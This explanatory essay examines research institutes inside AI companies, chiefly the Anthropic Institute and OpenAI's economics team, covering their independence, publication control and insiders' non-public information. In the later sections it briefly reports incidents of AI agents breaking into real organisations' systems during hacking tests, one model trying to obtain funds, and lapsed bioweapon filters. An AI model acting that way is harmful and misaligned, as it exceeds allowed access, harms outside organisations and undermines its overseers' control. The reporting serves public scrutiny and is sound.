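# Research institutes inside AI companies: independence, conflicts of interest and access to non-public information

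## What an in-house research institute is

An in-house research institute is a group within an AI company that studies how advanced AI models affect the rest of the world and publishes its findings for outside readers. A few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have one. Their research covers dangers, such as whether a model can break into computers, as well as social effects, jobs and wages. The people who run these institutes argue that only insiders can see what matters. Critics answer that a company that studies itself also chooses what the public learns. The clearest example of such an institute is the Anthropic Institute, announced on 11 March 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

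### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic formed the Institute by putting three existing research teams under one head, and promised to expand them. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what the models can do (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks how AI affects jobs and the economy. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes some of their work at the time. The red team had used Claude to search the code of the Firefox browser for security holes, and had then tested whether the model could work out how to exploit them on its own. Societal Impacts had just published a study of when and why workers let AI agents act alone. Economic Research publishes the Economic Index, a recurring report on which business tasks Anthropic's customers automate with Claude. Anthropic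 also planned new groups on forecasting AI progress and on AI and the legal system.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had run the company's public policy work for more than five years, leads the Institute under the new title of Head of Public Benefit. Hayden Field reported in The Verge's *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the Institute had a staff of about 30, which Clark expected to double every year. Anthropic as a whole had a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to the company's filing for a share sale, cited in thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

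Several of the founding hires came from universities or rival companies. Matt Botvinick, a resident fellow at Yale Law School and formerly a senior research director at Google DeepMind, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek took leave from his economics professorship at the University of Virginia to study how very powerful AI might change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI, joined to connect the economics work to model training.

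Much of Anthropic's safety research stayed outside the Institute. Anthropic's *Research* page lists separate teams for alignment, which tries to keep models helpful and honest, and interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it answers. It lists 50 posts for alignment and 35 for interpretability, compared with 39 for the Frontier Red Team, 30 for Societal Impacts and 28 for Economics. So the Institute does the safety work on what a model could do in the world, along with the social science.

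On 7 May, Anthropic (2026) set out the Institute's agenda in four areas. "Economic diffusion" covers who adopts AI and who gains from it. Its questions include how firms' structure will change if three people can do what used to take 300, and whether AI companies, working with governments, could control how fast AI spreads through a given industry, much as a central bank uses interest rates to influence the economy. "Threats and resilience" covers the harm people could do with AI. Its questions include whether AI favours the attacker or the defender in computing and biology, and whether the world needs something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow for crises involving AI systems.

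The other two areas are more directly about the models. Under "AI systems in the wild", the Institute plans to study, for instance, what happens to a population's beliefs when a large part of it consults the same few models, and how much a written "constitution" for an AI system influences its behaviour after release. "AI-driven R&D" concerns AI systems that help to build their own successors. Here Anthropic asks how to run a fire drill for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and whether governments or companies should have the power to slow one down. Some of these questions could be awkward for Anthropic's business, which is a point in the agenda's favour.

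Anthropic promised to publish more detailed data from the Economic Index, and to do so more often, so that the index can serve as an early warning of disruption at work. It also promised research on where society most needs to invest against new security risks, and more detail on how much AI tools have sped up its own work, which nobody outside the company could measure. These promises cover only the subjects of publication, so a company could keep all of them and still withhold a particular result. Anthropic expects to revise the research agenda. It drew up the questions with staff from across the company and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the governance body responsible for keeping the company to its public-benefit purpose.

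In the March announcement, Anthropic also said that it was enlarging its Public Policy team, putting Sarah Heck in charge of it and opening a Washington office that spring. Heck had worked at the payments company Stripe and at the White House National Security Council. According to SiliconANGLE, her team drafts the policy suggestions that Anthropic shares with lawmakers. The team and the Institute are separate on the organisation chart, but the separation is less clear in public. In NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (September 2026), Clark argued for common safety standards across the industry and for limits on exports of powerful chips to China. Export controls are among the subjects that Anthropic had assigned to Heck's team.

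### OpenAI and the other large developers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took a narrower approach, appointing Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji as its first chief economist in October 2024. Chatterji, a professor at Duke University, had coordinated the CHIPS semiconductor programme at the White House. His brief was to lead research into how AI will affect growth and job creation, including the economic effects of building AI infrastructure. In a podcast interview published by the investment firm iCapital, he recalled that he began by talking to people who had been chief economists in industry and had used their economics to help their organisations. The corporate chief economist is an older model than the think tank, and has usually put advising the company ahead of advising the public.

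The Economic Research team that grew up around Chatterji includes full-time staff and outside researchers. OpenAI lists three Economists in Residence, who work part-time, leading their own projects and contributing to the company's: Annie Liang of Northwestern University, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School. Three doctoral students, from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard Business School, contribute as Visiting Researchers. The team also supports members of the Economic Research Exchange, who pursue their own projects. Its first cohort consists of 14 individuals or small groups at universities in North America, Europe and Japan. The staff, Economists in Residence and Visiting Researchers work with the company's own data. At an OpenAI online event, *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data*, a labour economist from the team joined Chatterji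 and two outside academics to discuss what can be learned about work from OpenAI's usage data (records of what people do with an AI product, which researchers usually study as grouped totals).

Microsoft probably comes closest among the other large companies. In July 2025 Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft Research published an analysis of 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot, which they used to score occupations by how well AI could help with their tasks. Later that year a new Microsoft body, the AI Economy Institute, began to publish reports on how AI was spreading between countries. Google had ethicists and safety researchers at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and a chief economist in the parent company, but no single body that joined them. Meta had no such body by the end of 2025. Its AI laboratories published mainly technical research, and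 in 2023 it had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to product work. These companies reorganise often, so the comparison may not hold for long after 2025.

Only Anthropic put safety, social and economic research under one head. Its stated reason was that it expected far more dramatic progress within two years, and thought society would soon face questions about jobs, threats and self-improving AI all at once. In the May agenda it added that research on AI's effects needs close contact with the newest systems, as it had long said of safety research. Clark gave Field two further reasons. He felt that he had spent too much of the previous year on policy matters such as SB 53, a California AI law, and too little on AI's progress. He also said that "people tend to buy trust" and called safety research a profit center. Field and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal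 think tank to study AI's impact on society* both noted that the launch came days after Anthropic sued the US government, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. Field also mentioned the company's reported plans to sell shares. Clark replied that he had been thinking of such a role since November, which would put the idea well before the dispute, then only weeks old. His reply reasonably answers the point about the lawsuit but doesn't rule out the commercial motive, which he had raised himself.

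### Four questions

At an in-house research institute, the AI developer employs the researchers, pays for the work, owns the data they use and decides on publication. These four features together distinguish it from other kinds of research group.

SiliconANGLE calls Anthropic's Institute a business unit, and its staff work for the company. The company also provides its funding and computing power, and some of the research needs a lot of computing power. Clark told Field that Anthropic allocates computing power week by week according to what seems most important, apart from the share used to train its newest models. The Institute has no fixed portion, though he expected no conflicts. Anthropic's case for the Institute depends on non-public information, meaning what a developer knows about its models, users, methods and incidents but has not published. On the Institute's page, Anthropic invites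 applicants to "help us surface what only a frontier lab can see."

Publication is the least settled of the four. Anthropic promised in March that the Institute would report "candidly". Field asked Clark what would happen if the researchers found something that made the company look bad. He answered that the co-founders share similar values about disclosure, that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter lets it pursue aims other than profit), and that he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed the week before that transparency is important even when it brings bad press. These assurances are about particular people, and in Field's account Clark named no rule that would bind their successors.

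According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed for a share sale, the company's seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while the Trust elects a majority of the directors. Clark is one of the seven, so the person who decides what the Institute tells the public will also help to control the company it reports on.

Other bodies that study AI, or seem to, give different answers. The table shows the usual pattern, and individual contracts vary.

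| Body | Who employs the researchers | Who pays | Whose data | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house institute | The developer | The developer | The developer's, much of it non-public | The developer |
| Product research | The developer | The developer | The developer's | The developer, which mostly keeps results inside |
| Lobbying team | The developer | The developer | Whatever supports the case | The developer |
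| Company-funded foundation | The foundation | The developer, through gifts or shares | Mostly public | The foundation |
| Grant programme | A university or other outside body | The developer, in part | Public, or what the developer shares | The researcher, within the grant's terms |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator | Donors, a government or the developer | The developer's models, by agreement | The evaluator, within the terms of access |
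| University laboratory | The university | The university, public funders, donors | Its own, or public | The researchers |

The first three rows are nearly identical, so the four questions are not enough to distinguish an in-house institute from the company's other staff. The definition must also include whom the research is for. An in-house research institute is therefore a research body that an AI developer employs and funds, and that publishes on AI's risks, social effects or economics for readers outside the company.

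Even so, the same team may do both institute work and product research. Anthropic writes on its *Societal Impacts* page that the team publishes what it learns and also uses the findings to change Claude's behaviour, write new evaluations and improve products. Hitzig's job description suggests a similar mix. It therefore makes more sense to classify individual pieces of work than researchers. The team did the work of an in-house institute when it published the results of a survey in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI. If the same researchers find that Claude handles some kind of conversation badly and the company fixes it without publishing the finding, that is product research.

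Research differs from lobbying in whether somebody fixed the conclusion beforehand. A lobbyist starts from the company's position and looks for support, while a researcher has to be free to reach an answer that the company dislikes. A reader who sees only the finished report can't easily tell which of the two wrote it. The distinction is especially hard to maintain in economics, because its practical use is to guide policy. Anthropic says on its team page, *Economics*, that it wants reliable data to inform the decisions of workers, employers and policymakers, and AI companies have a lot at stake in what policymakers decide. This doesn't make the research wrong, but an institute run by a former head of public policy who still argues for the company's proposals on the radio will have to work harder to persuade people that its findings came before its policy positions.

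The last rows of the table are easier, because somebody other than the developer employs the researchers. Those researchers can still depend heavily on the developer. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage and did their own analysis, but Anthropic collected the data for them. These groups fall somewhere between the Institute and an ordinary university laboratory, which collects its own data or uses data that anyone can get. They are outsiders on three of the four questions. An outside evaluator differs in that it exists to check a developer's claims. Clark told NPR that his company lacks one: "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying."

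### Two hard cases

Korinek is still a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave, but by the four questions his work at Anthropic is not university research. During the leave he works in Anthropic's Economic Research team, which the company funds, with access to the company's data and under whatever publication practice the company follows. His university affiliation is evidence of his competence, but it doesn't show who can stop a paper. Because he has a post to return to, he has less to lose by quarrelling with Anthropic, and that may protect his independence more than a contract clause would.

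The part-time appointments at OpenAI are harder to classify, because Liang, Collis and Tambe have two employers at once. Here again it is better to classify the work than the person. A paper that one of them writes with OpenAI's team from OpenAI's usage data is in-house research, whatever affiliation it lists. A paper written at Northwestern or Wharton from public data is not, though readers should still know about the author's tie to the company. Affiliations are not a reliable guide. A biography of Chatterji that MIT posted with a podcast gives him a distinguished professorship at Duke but also describes him as on leave from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main network of American academic economists. Someone working full-time for a company can be on leave from one institution and in good standing at another.

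The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit parent, is harder to classify. It held about 26% of the for-profit company after a restructuring in October 2025 and appoints its board. The Foundation is now hiring its own economists. OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Econ Lab* advertises a job running a small team that will bring together economists who take very powerful AI seriously, try out simulated economies and develop new economic theory. The money comes from an initial $250 million that the Foundation has committed to grants, partnerships and its own work.

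Strictly, the Econ Lab is not an in-house institute, because the Foundation, not OpenAI the company, employs its staff and presumably decides what they publish. But the Foundation has a say in running the company, and its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so a finding that hurt OpenAI would also hurt the Lab's funder. If the Lab's researchers can use OpenAI's non-public information, the Lab will have the Institute's main advantage and most of its difficulties. Otherwise, it looks more like a university department with a single donor who has a large stake in its findings.

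OpenAI's foundation has power over the company, whereas Anthropic has power over its new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns. In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the Fund, subject to stockholder approval, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). By thezvi's reading of the filing, the shares carry no vote while the Fund holds them. Anthropic has yet to publish the details of the Fund's governance, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The Fund exists to give money away and is not a research institute, but if it hired researchers and published their work, that work would be in-house by all four questions.

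Anthropic also explained why it did not put its research there. It wrote that safety and interpretability research has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and so belongs in the company. Commercial value is therefore part of its stated reason for keeping this research in-house.

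## What the companies know that outsiders do not

The case for an in-house institute depends on how much a developer's staff know that outsiders don't, and on how long that information stays private. It includes five kinds of information: usage data, the capabilities of unreleased models, training and safety methods, measurements of the company's own research speed, and incidents and internal decisions. Some of it becomes public within weeks, and some never does.

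### Five kinds of non-public information

Usage data is the most closely held information. Each developer has records only for its own products, and it can't simply publish them, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' business. The records normally stay inside the company permanently. Outsiders instead get grouped totals, such as those in Anthropic's Economic Index, on the subjects the company has chosen to count. These totals tend to appear months after the conversations. Microsoft's study of Copilot, published in July 2025, used conversations from January to September 2024.

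The people who train and test a new model learn its capabilities first, followed by other staff once the company starts using it internally. Outsiders normally find out at release, when the developer publishes a system card, a report on its tests of the model. The wait has varied a lot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety-testing group Apollo Research, collected the few cases on the public record. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and announced it in March 2024, with a small preview for trusted partners but no wide release. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

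The wait was shorter for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at breaking into computers for general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. Outsiders heard of the model sooner, in late March, only because a wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system had left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone and Fortune broke the story, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

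Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of a "Model 2", more capable than anything it sold, for coding and for generating training data. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) calculates that Model 2 leads by about a month of progress on a general index of capability. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can stand in for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model it had offered to customers. The lead is therefore larger on the work that matters most to an AI company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that outsiders should care about models they will never use because companies use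 their best internal systems to build the next public ones, and because there are no customers or journalists to notice when something goes wrong with an internal system.

Research staff know their company's training and safety methods, though companies keep some projects from most of their employees. Companies publish some of these methods in papers, sometimes years late, and keep the rest secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some developers as highly transparent, but finds that the public and policymakers generally know little about how companies build and safeguard the most advanced models. It accepts that trade secrets justify some of this secrecy. Anthropic (2025) says it removed text from a report on the risk of sabotage by its models where the text would help people misuse AI, or would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified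 by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic itself judged that benefit, although it let one outside evaluator read the removed text and comment on the cuts.

Only the company can measure how much AI speeds up its own research, and it may not measure this well. METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, reviewed Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had maxed out most of the ordinary tests, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. These kinds of results now reach the public fairly quickly. Anthropic publishes them in system cards and in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*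 (2026). Its R&D Automation Index for August 2026 appeared in September. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, the point at which the company would start to worry, but that it was less sure of this than before. An outsider who reads that statement knows nearly as much as many employees do, because the company has little good evidence.

Companies have no set schedule for publishing incidents and internal decisions. Usually a few executives and security staff know about them first. Some never become public, and the rest come out when the company chooses to disclose them, when a victim or a leaker does, or when a law requires a report.

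*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers regularly report on their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. To protect secrets, developers could keep the public version general or let auditors see the details under secure conditions. The paper notes that more openness about AI research could speed up the race between companies, but describes this risk as minimal.

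### A job worth two and a half months

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the value of insiders' information. His median guess is that the private information that normally comes with a job at one frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would be as useful to him as knowing now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now, including about the other companies. He counts only information that would help to make AI go well, and ignores the job's other benefits, such as using the newest models before anyone else.

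He reaches the figure by considering three areas. He thinks the most important is safety practice. Employees know much more than he does about how companies train current models to behave, what goes wrong and how they fix it. His main example is character training, the process that gives a model its personality and values. He would like to know how companies combine it with the training that makes models more capable. Employees also see how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, which is hard to judge from outside even though it isn't exactly secret. Some employees told him that inside information had moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI, while others said it had made little difference.

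OpenAI publishes the specification its models are supposed to follow, and Anthropic writes about its models' personas. One of Shlegeris's readers objected that character training is therefore already fairly open. The objection is only partly right, because a specification describes how a model should behave, while Shlegeris wants to know how training produces that behavior and whether it succeeds.

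The second thing companies know before outsiders do is what their unreleased models are capable of. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) about seven months before its release. It kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. That is Shlegeris's count, from November 2023, when the project was called Q*, to the release in September 2024. He thinks such long periods of secrecy are now rare, because companies release most models soon after testing them. Mythos was an exception, but Anthropic published its test results about six weeks after the model went into internal use, according to the dates in the system card (Shlegeris says a month). Insiders can also misjudge what they have, as they did with ChatGPT, whose success surprised the people who built it.

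He puts algorithms last. He thinks three technical secrets mattered for safety, all of which are now public. Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training text, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI learned early how much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could improve a model that reasons in writing. It also learned early that simply doing more of this on long, multi-step tasks would not bring enormous gains. Otherwise, he doubts that the companies know much about algorithms that outsiders don't, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, are not far behind the closed ones despite having less computing power.

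Estimates differ on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* estimates eight to ten months on private benchmarks, which are harder for developers to train on, though some turned out not to be fully private. Shlegeris acknowledges that many open models probably learned from the outputs of closed ones, which would make the gap in know-how larger than the gap in scores. The longer estimate weakens his claim that the companies have few technical secrets, but it affects his conclusion less because he also argues that such secrets seldom matter for safety. He writes that none of the publicly known changes to model architecture since GPT-1 is important for understanding alignment.

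### What the figure leaves out

Shlegeris says his figure of 2.5 months is a guess. He reports that it is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked, and wishes someone would do a proper survey. The guess is also for a very well-informed outsider, since he talks to company researchers all the time and hears industry rumours, including the occasional leak. A labour economist or a legislator's aide has none of this and would have much more to gain from the job, so 2.5 months is probably near the bottom of the range for outsiders in general.

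Although the figure is a length of time, waiting will not give outsiders everything the companies know. They can learn roughly what a model can do once it is released, but they will not see usage data, because nobody is going to publish the records. In principle his comparison could still value usage data, by asking how many months of advance public news it would be worth giving up, but he makes estimates only for safety practice, capabilities and algorithms. Usage data is the information that matters most to an institute that studies jobs or the social effects of chatbots. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the estimate about the advantage of a company's safety researchers, but very little about that of its economists.

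A job also gives access to only one company's information. Shlegeris points out that the interesting secret may be at a competitor, and that companies hide some projects from their own staff. He estimates that being a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive. The crystal ball covers every company, which partly explains why so few months of it can match a whole job. The same limit applies to in-house institutes. Anthropic's researchers can study how people use Claude, but they are outsiders when it comes to ChatGPT.

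Some of his readers thought he had undervalued the job. One argued that reading a company's results teaches less than running experiments there. Another said that people inside work on promising ideas for years before the company knows whether they will succeed, and that even this early talk tells an insider more than anything on social media. The same reader believed that companies had kept many trade secrets, but couldn't reconcile this with their small lead over open models. By contrast, one commenter said that employees who are sure their company has the secret may ignore good research done elsewhere.

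### Will the gap close?

Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink for a while and then perhaps grow a great deal. Competition now forces companies to release models quickly, and he doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. The leading companies are close together: according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

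The pressure would ease if one company pulled ahead, for instance because its own AI was speeding up its research. That company could keep its best models to itself, and the gossip might stop too. Research would also be moving faster by then, so an outsider two months behind could find that much of his work no longer mattered. Shlegeris concludes that the companies may be most secretive when information matters most. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected them to release such models publicly. Some thought that commercial pressure, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting would get the information out anyway.

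The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's reports on its own risks have become more current. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published on 28 October, largely described the situation up to 20 August, so readers were ten weeks behind. The Risk Report of August 2026 was only a month behind. But Anthropic kept both Mythos Preview and Model 2 from the general public when its rivals were close, although competition was supposed to prevent this. Outsiders learned that the models existed and roughly how good they were, but most could not test them.

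Incidents become public differently, because competition doesn't force companies to publish their mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The full reports, one from OpenAI and two from METR and Redwood, came out on 26 August.

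Anthropic then reviewed its old tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that the tests dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. As thezvi points out, the company had not noticed them until OpenAI's trouble prompted the review. So for most of the three months or more before disclosure, Anthropic didn't know about the breaches either, and an employee who joined in May would have learned nothing about them.

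A longer gap in the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic made it public on 14 August 2026, about four months after it ended. The company was again slow to notice the problem, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is. If Anthropic found the problem when it fixed it, its staff knew about it for those four months before the public did, which is longer than Shlegeris's estimate of how far ahead insiders are overall.

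These disclosures also left outsiders with unanswered questions. On 10 August, Texas congressman Greg Casar demanded information about the breaches, and Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, his office wrote that Anthropic had not made clear which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. The office also asked how one model had tried to obtain funds, how close it came to succeeding, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth.

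## The argument that inside access gives better understanding

A company can know more than everyone else about its models and still produce worse research on them, so defenders of in-house institutes need to explain how having information leads to understanding AI's effects. Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* argued for close contact with the newest models in safety research. In the Institute's May agenda, Anthropic writes that "the same logic applies" to research on security, the economy and society.

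This access argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can answer certain questions about AI's effects without non-public information.
2. Researchers inside a company can use that information better than outsiders who receive part of it.
3. What those researchers learn reaches the public undistorted.

The public gains a better understanding of AI only if all three claims are true. If only the last is false, for example, the company understands AI well, but that is of limited use to anyone else.

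The argument in *Core Views* applies better to some subjects than others. Safety researchers, and red teams testing whether an unreleased model can break into computers, study the model itself, and the newest models are inside the company. Economists study workers and firms, nearly all of which are outside it. Anthropic does offer some evidence from its own offices, writing that it can see software engineering changing radically and its "internal economy" starting to shift. But people who build AI models and get the strongest ones first are not typical workers. For economics and social effects, the argument for inside access depends mainly on usage data.

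### Counting what people do with Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index relies on a tool that Anthropic introduced in *Clio* (2024) and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Claude reads each conversation and notes features such as topic, language and number of turns. The tool groups similar conversations, and Claude gives each group a title and a summary that leaves out private details. The tool removes groups with too few users or conversations, in case they point to an individual. Claude then checks the remaining summaries before they reach the analysts, who see only the groups.

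For the Index, Claude also matches each conversation to the nearest entry in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of nearly 20,000 work tasks and the occupations they belong to. Claude matches the task, not the user's job, so an accountant who asks Claude to repair a piece of software would probably add to the total for software developers. Anthropic's figure for an occupation is therefore the share of use that involved that occupation's tasks.

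Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that 37.2% of queries in the first edition of the index came under computing and mathematics, mostly software engineering. Anthropic classified 57% of use as augmentation, where a person works on a task together with Claude, and 43% as automation, where Claude does the task directly. Clark told Axios that the difference between delegating a task fully and "batting the ball back and forth" with the model was subtle.

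The September 2025 edition added a comparison of countries. Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Richer countries generally scored higher. Anthropic reported that the United States accounted for 21.6% of all use, the largest share of any country, and released the data openly. It also studied companies that connect Claude to their own software through its API, where 77% of use followed the automation pattern, according to Claims Journal (2025).

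For the January 2026 edition, which covers conversations from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) used Claude to assess more aspects of the anonymised transcripts, including whether it had succeeded at the task. By its assessment, Claude succeeded at most tasks, but less often at those that would take a person longer. On Claude.ai, the consumer service, augmentation led automation by 52% to 45%, reversing the order seen in August. The tasks people brought to Claude required 14.4 years of education on average, compared with 13.2 across the economy. Anthropic also recalculated how much of each occupation Claude can do, weighting tasks by Claude's success rate and their importance to the job. Claude was proficient in a large part of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, among others. Another edition followed in June 2026.

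Without the Index, outsiders would still have known roughly how far AI had spread. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and in early August 2025 about 9.7% said they did. The survey has broader coverage than Anthropic's records because it includes customers of every AI company and firms that use no AI. But it gives much less detail about the tasks firms use AI for. To study those, researchers can ask workers, who may not remember, or use public collections of chatbot conversations such as WildChat, which Anthropic says capture only specific contexts. So the first premise holds for detailed records of tasks. Anthropic names the Index as an example of data that it would otherwise not have shared.

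The Index is much less useful for finding out whether AI is taking people's jobs. It records what people ask Claude to do, and those conversations don't show when an employer decides to hire fewer people. Amodei had predicted that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level jobs. When a reporter asked whether the September 2025 figures supported this prediction, Sarah Heck, then Anthropic's head of external affairs, answered, "We don't know. This data shows something new is happening." To find out, economists need payroll records and employment statistics, which employers and governments hold and to which AI companies have no special access.

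### Measuring Anthropic's own research

The first premise is stronger when the subject is the company's own work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks show a lot about what models can do, but argues that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

Some readers thought the report's evidence fell short. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic had not separated the gains from AI's help from those due to more computing power, more data or human research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch", arguing that the company had shown its people could code faster and had presented this as a system improving itself.

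Anthropic followed in September with a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL3, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

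A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic rated the automation of model development tasks. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organised them into 542 entries at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader then assigned the automation level.

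By this measure, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none of it was at AL5. The 26% figure doesn't measure how much faster the research is going, because a task that Claude leads may take as long as before, or may not have been delaying anything important.

An outsider without inside data would have had to judge the speed of AI progress from the test scores of released models, and would probably have got it wrong. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and that its rate has otherwise not changed. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

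For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was the growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

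Anthropic's system cards had already made part of this public. The card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. All three estimates depend on information from inside the company.

METR also tried to answer the question that Tom's Hardware had raised. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

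### One company's customers

The second premise compares insiders with outsiders who have some of the data. Insiders have real advantages in this comparison. They can go back to the conversations with a new question, they know when a product change has altered the figures, and they can ask the colleague who wrote a definition what it was meant to cover. Outsiders can rarely do these things, and even the research groups in Anthropic's pilot needed the company to collect the data for them. But insiders see only their own company's customers.

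For example, suppose that coding makes up 40% of conversations with one company's chatbot and 15% of those with a rival's, and that the rival has four times as many conversations. For every 100 conversations at the first company, 40 are about coding, while 60 of the rival's 400 are. Coding therefore accounts for 100 of the 500 conversations, or 20%. A researcher with a perfect record of every conversation at the first company might report that coding is 40% of AI use, which is twice the true figure. An outsider who knew only the two percentages and the relative sizes would calculate the correct figure.

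The error can affect trends too. If the rival grows until it is nine times as large as the first company, coding falls to 17.5% of the two companies' combined conversations. Its share at each company stays the same, so researchers at either one would see no change in their own data.

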